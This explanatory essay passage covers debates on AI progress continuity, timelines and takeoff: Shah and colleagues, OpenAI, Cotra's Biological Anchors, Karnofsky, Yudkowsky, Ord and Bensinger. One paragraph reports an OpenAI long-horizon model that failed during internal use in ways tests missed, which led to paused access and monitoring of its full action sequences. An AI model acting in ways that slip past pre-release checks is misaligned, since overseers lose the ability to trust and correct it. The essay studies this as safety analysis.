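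Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. Their safety measures therefore don't need to withstand an arbitrarily capable AI. Developers can plan for the systems that might plausibly appear over the next several steps of scaling, test their methods as they go, and leave more powerful ones for later. Surprises are tolerable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be, and if progress were completely unpredictable, adequate protection would be impractical.

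They support the assumption partly with history. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, because progress comes from many separate streams of work. New AI models sometimes gain a narrow skill unexpectedly, but they almost never go from chance performance to over 90% in a single step of scaling.

This still allows for AI to improve quickly. Shah and colleagues set no limit on progress per month, because AI may come to do the research that improves AI. They discuss a simple economic model in which computing power stays fixed and AI does all the research. In this model, progress keeps accelerating if the ratio of the benefit of extra research effort to the growing difficulty of finding new ideas exceeds 1. The best data, from computer chess, put the ratio at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas the middle estimate is above 1, but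 not by a statistically significant amount. So the evidence doesn't settle whether software progress could keep accelerating in this way.

Continuous progress may be less comforting than it sounds, since steady additions to Fermi's pile still led to an abrupt change. Shah and colleagues would count an AI's own research as one of the inputs, so progress could surge suddenly in calendar time and still be smooth relative to the research behind it. They expect AI to be doing most of the safety research by then, which would let safety keep pace. That depends on people being able to check the AI's work when events are moving very fast, and Shah and colleagues describe the handover as a period of elevated risk.

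### Learning from one system before building the next

OpenAI draws a similar lesson from gradual progress. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it says it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress were discontinuous, it argues, developers could only rehearse for that moment by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI says it did with its 2019 language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one.

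Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and worked on the release of GPT-2, disputed this history. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling the release "100% consistent" with OpenAI's present approach, because the company released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. If he is right, OpenAI prepared for a worse case than it expected while also learning from experience.

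Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew the opposite conclusion from uncertainty, arguing in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objected that even smooth growth can be too fast to learn from. If growth is exponential, people who wait to see its effects before responding will respond too late. For example, if an AI's abilities double every six months and a new safeguard takes two years to build, the finished safeguard will have to work on a system sixteen times as capable as the one that prompted it.

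In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and began monitoring its full sequence of actions, then restored limited access. The company concluded that the experience supported its approach of learning from deployment.

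The experience does show that use can reveal faults that testing misses, but that also makes it risky to rely on tests before release. The company could learn from these failures only because it could still pause the model and repair it. Yudkowsky's 2001 standard was about errors that nobody can repair, and a record of repairable errors gives little assurance that the next one will be repairable.

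## How has the distinction been used in debates about timelines and takeoff?

Yudkowsky's contrast was about the speed of takeoff, and neither of his 2001 tables contained a date. Other writers have since applied it to timelines. If advanced AI arrives early, people have less time to prepare, just as a fast takeoff leaves them less time to react. A cautious planner therefore leans towards early dates, while a cautious forecaster leans towards late ones.

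### From takeoff speed to arrival dates

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky used "conservative" in the forecaster's sense. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, was explaining a report on timelines by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". After going through the arguments, he thought Cotra's dates were more likely to be too late than too early, but he kept his own best guesses close to hers because he preferred "to err on the conservative side" in such estimates.

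A reader who commented on the essay was very surprised by the word "conservative" because they would have applied it to the earlier date, which leaves less time to prepare. The reader also remembered the philosopher Toby Ord describing a similar confusion among AI researchers, perhaps at a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) describes a conference where everyone agreed that uncertainty about timelines called for "conservative assumptions". Half of them meant allowing for "unfortunately slow scientific progress", and the other half meant allowing for an "unfortunately quick onset of the risk". Ord compares this to a disagreement between Fermi and Szilard. As Szilard remembered it, Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the possibility of an atomic bomb, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the bomb would come and taking precautions.

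Ord's wording makes the first group sound somewhat more like planners than like people who want to avoid wild predictions. Someone counting on AI to cure diseases has good reason to allow for slow progress, since that is what would disappoint them. Ord believes much of the tension over AI risk comes from these two ideas of a responsible guess. That may be too generous to both sides, since people also disagree about the probabilities themselves.

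A survey in Ord's book shows that the two readings of "conservative" can lead to dates decades apart. In 2016, more than 300 machine learning researchers estimated when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave a 50% chance by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2025. A forecaster could fairly report 2061 while a planner prepared for 2025. That year has passed without such an AI, but this doesn't show that preparing was a mistake, since the researchers had put the chance of that outcome at 90%.

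Karnofsky replied to the reader that "conservative" can reasonably mean being slow to depart from conventional wisdom. He thought the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to give a new problem more attention. This is a sensible rule for deciding which problems deserve attention, but it contains no information about when AI will arrive. If a forecaster uses it to adjust the date, a planner can't tell how many of the years come from evidence and how many from the rule.

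### How Cotra reached her dates

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors, asked when somebody could afford to train an AI that matched the human brain. Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, goes through the calculation. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second. Cotra allowed an AI ten times as many, in case its design was less efficient, and then estimated in six ways how much computing its training would take:

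| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|
| What a human brain computes while growing up | 10^24 |
| A neural network that learns from tasks lasting minutes | 10^30 |
| A neural network that learns from tasks lasting hours | 10^33 |
| The amount of information in the human genome | 10^33 |
| A neural network that learns from tasks lasting years | 10^36 |
| What all animal brains computed over the course of evolution | 10^41 |

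The highest figure is 10^17 times the lowest. Cotra gave the most weight, 30%, to the network that learns from tasks lasting hours.

Her next step, in simplified form, converts an amount of computing into a date. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^33 of them would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone had. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better methods halve the amount needed just as quickly, the cost falls to about $150 billion by 2040. If the largest training budget is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches about $180 billion in 2040, which is enough to cover that cost.

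Cotra's full model combined all six estimates and limited how much of a country's income anyone would spend. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's summary gives over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. By Cotra's demanding definition, transformative AI would speed up economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

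Alexander put his own assumptions into her spreadsheet, and the median moved only to about 2065. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did the same and remembers getting a median of about 2030. Two people can use a model that gives either answer to see what they disagree about, but not to determine which of them is right.

### A best guess or a late bound?

Cotra's calculation estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI will become affordable. If that route works, somebody will have taken it or found a cheaper one by then. On this reading, her date is a soft upper bound, meaning that transformative AI will probably arrive no later. Karnofsky defends the report this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

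Cotra, whom Karnofsky quotes at length in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, thought her probabilities could be wrong in either direction. She accepted that cheaper routes should make them too low, and some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that they were. But she also saw reasons why they might be too high. Especially in the first few years, a developer might have enough computing power but still lack the data, testing or regulatory approval. She decided to treat the result as a "rough central estimate", and admitted that she was combining many considerations in her head that a more careful analysis would separate.

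Karnofsky also wrote that he and Cotra were both inclined to make "a fair amount of adjustment in a conservative direction" because of the burden of proof, though he was more inclined to do so than she was. The published median was therefore partly a late bound and partly a best guess, and it included some deliberate conservatism in the forecaster's sense.

Yudkowsky rejected both readings. His 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* begins with an imagined argument with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power and extended a graph to see when supercomputers would match it. His date for the supercomputers was off by only about two years, but strong AI did not follow.

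Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph for the first and almost nothing for the others. If even one of the three is unknown, the prediction is unreliable, however regular the graph looks.

Later in the dialogue he questioned the upper bound, which holds only if the expensive route leads to human-level AI at all. He thought it probably didn't. He expected progress from scaling up the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to level off not very far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky answered that something close to that design was a strong contender for reaching human-level AI, particularly with decades of further invention. AI has since gone far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky, but developers also changed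 how they train their models, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's claim about scaling alone.

Karnofsky also defended Moravec. He expected transformative AI around 2060, so he found Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020 impressive compared with the usual view that nothing of the kind was coming. He saw Cotra's report in the same way, as a tool for moving people away from "This is nowhere close to happening, ignore it". An estimate that errs on the late side is a stronger argument for such readers, because even that date falls within their children's lifetimes.

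A planner needs to know how likely AI is to arrive before safety work is finished. A passenger who hears that the train will leave by noon at the latest, and turns up at noon, will probably miss it. Likewise, a team that needs until 2045 to finish its safety work might look at Cotra's median of 2052 and think it has seven years to spare. Even if her figures are a fair central estimate, a straight line between 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052 gives about a 37% chance that AI arrives before the team is ready. If they are a late bound, the chance is higher, but her report doesn't give a figure for how much.

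The difference can be large. In a later discussion, a commenter who had overseen Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, evidently Karnofsky, put the chance of transformative AI by "2031 or so" at over 50%. Cotra's report had put it at 10%. Their definitions of transformative AI don't match exactly, but a planner who chose a 2031 deadline to limit the risk of finishing too late to 10% would, on the newer estimate, face a risk above 50%.

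### Can a funder forecast late and plan early?

That discussion began when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, made an accusation against Open Philanthropy and invited its staff to refute it. He believed that a median timeline of about thirty years and a low estimate of the risk of ruin had determined the foundation's grants before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He also said in advance that pointing to a publicly admitted 10% chance by 2036 would be no defence. In his analogy, someone on a sinking ship is calling the passengers to the lifeboats when a man in an expensive suit stands up and announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week.

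Several commenters on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued, in effect, that Open Philanthropy had kept its forecasts separate from its plans. One believed that most of its AI safety money had gone to scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk than the ones Yudkowsky described, and cited a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky said that a chance of over 10% before 2036 was important to the priority he gave AI. Another, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, thought the median forecast hardly affected technical grants, since people nearly always prefer to work on the cases where AI comes early because those are easier to influence.

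The commenter, evidently Karnofsky, made the same distinction under the heading "Good predictions vs. good decisions". Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten years left, or five, or three. He compared himself to a trader, who has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk, but doesn't need a full probability distribution for its future price. He thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was plenty of reason to act urgently.

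If these accounts are right, Open Philanthropy behaved much like the owners of the toll bridge, forecasting a late date but planning for an early one. Yudkowsky thought this didn't work. He wrote that when funders tell researchers that AI is probably many years off but they would like some papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. He suspected that researchers know what their funders want to hear. He gave little evidence for this, and the commenter from the research centre remembered a foundation employee refusing to reveal a belief so that grantees wouldn't adapt to it.

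His complaint exposes a weakness in the analogy. A large funder's published timeline affects what many other people prepare for, whereas engineers don't normally use a bridge's revenue forecast to decide how strong to make it. Publishing the planner's early date has its own dangers. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. They wanted their view kept private because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get into and miss the warning about risk.

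It is also too early to call Cotra's dates bad. The economist Matthew Barnett pointed out that her definition requires an enormous jump in growth, and his own median date for that jump is about 2045. Not everyone around the foundation shared Cotra's dates. In 2017, Ord had asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, himself included, for their timelines. Their medians ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle.

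By July 2026 Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, as he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026). He couldn't rule out that it would come within nine months, and he wanted governments to hedge against that without overcommitting to it. Some useful projects, such as treaties and new institutions, take many years. Starting its own AI programme would be pointless for Europe if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away. Ord proposes that different people specialise in different timelines.

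This limits where the 2001 contrast applies. A bridge that holds a tank will also hold a minivan, but a plan that pays off only if AI arrives next year may be worthless if it arrives in 2040. Assuming an early date is conservative for work that has to be finished before AI arrives, but it is a poor way to decide whether a slow project is worth starting.

### Is it conservative to act on a 10% risk?

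Bensinger applied the contrast to the people who build AI. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, he quoted the toll bridge passage to criticize machine learning researchers who predict modest effects because such predictions sound responsible. He argued that people who see themselves only as careful predictors, and never as decision-makers, push the discussion towards taking more extreme risks, because the extreme possibilities sound too outlandish to mention.

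Bensinger cited a 2022 survey in which 48% of the researchers who answered gave a probability of at least 10% that the long-term effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". His earlier wording made this sound like half of all researchers, and he changed it after a reader objected. Only 738 of about 4,271 had replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. His main point was that he rarely saw anyone in the field talk as though a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe was a serious matter. That point survives the correction because it concerns the people who did answer.

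Bensinger did not want small probabilities to dominate the argument, as they could in Yudkowsky's 2001 sum. He wrote that if extinction from AI were very unlikely, it shouldn't get major attention, because there are enough other dangers. But he thought disaster was very likely. He expected AI to develop advanced nanotechnology within a few months to a few years of matching human scientists and engineers. He was looking for any hope of survival and did not expect a comfortable safety margin.

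When a reader asked for the reasoning in numbers, Bensinger conceded that he was "not actually calling for much 'conservatism'". The word would fit someone who hedges against a one-in-a-thousand risk, as bridge designers do, whereas he was asking people to take a one-in-ten risk seriously. The reader later objected that treating 10% as 10% isn't conservatism, but Bensinger had already granted most of that point. His argument relies only on the ordinary rule that people should act on the probabilities they hold, without an engineer's extra margin.

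People often break that rule, and his best example is about takeoff. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a hard takeoff at around 30%. Bensinger kept meeting people who seemed to have adopted Christiano's views, yet they neither planned for a hard takeoff nor explained why they thought it less likely than he did. They were ignoring an outcome just because it wasn't the most likely one. Even by ordinary standards of caution, a 30% chance is worth planning for, just as a 30% chance of rain makes most people think about an umbrella.

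The reader suspected that people who write 10% in a survey believe something much lower, because it was hard to picture someone starting at 50%, lowering it to 10% out of caution, and then deciding that 10% is fine. If so, the toll bridge is the wrong argument for them, because they would first need a reason to believe their own number.

### When a forecast triggers the precaution

A planner can also build a forecast into the plan. Suppose an AI developer promises extra safeguards as soon as it either observes AI speeding up its own research or expects this to happen. The promise somewhat resembles a conservative design assumption, because the developer doesn't wait for complete evidence. If it waited to see the speedup, it might have little time to respond, especially if the speedup also shortened the time between models.

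But the promise is less strict than a conservative design assumption. Yudkowsky's engineer builds for ten times the traffic he expects, while this company prepares only for what it expects. If the company expected no acceleration but thought there was a 5% chance of a severe one, it might never have to act on its promise. Under a conservative design assumption, it would still have to prepare.

The safeguards also depend on the company's forecasts, and they come too late if the company underestimates the acceleration. The same error matters less to a designer who has already assumed that progress could be several times faster than anyone predicts.
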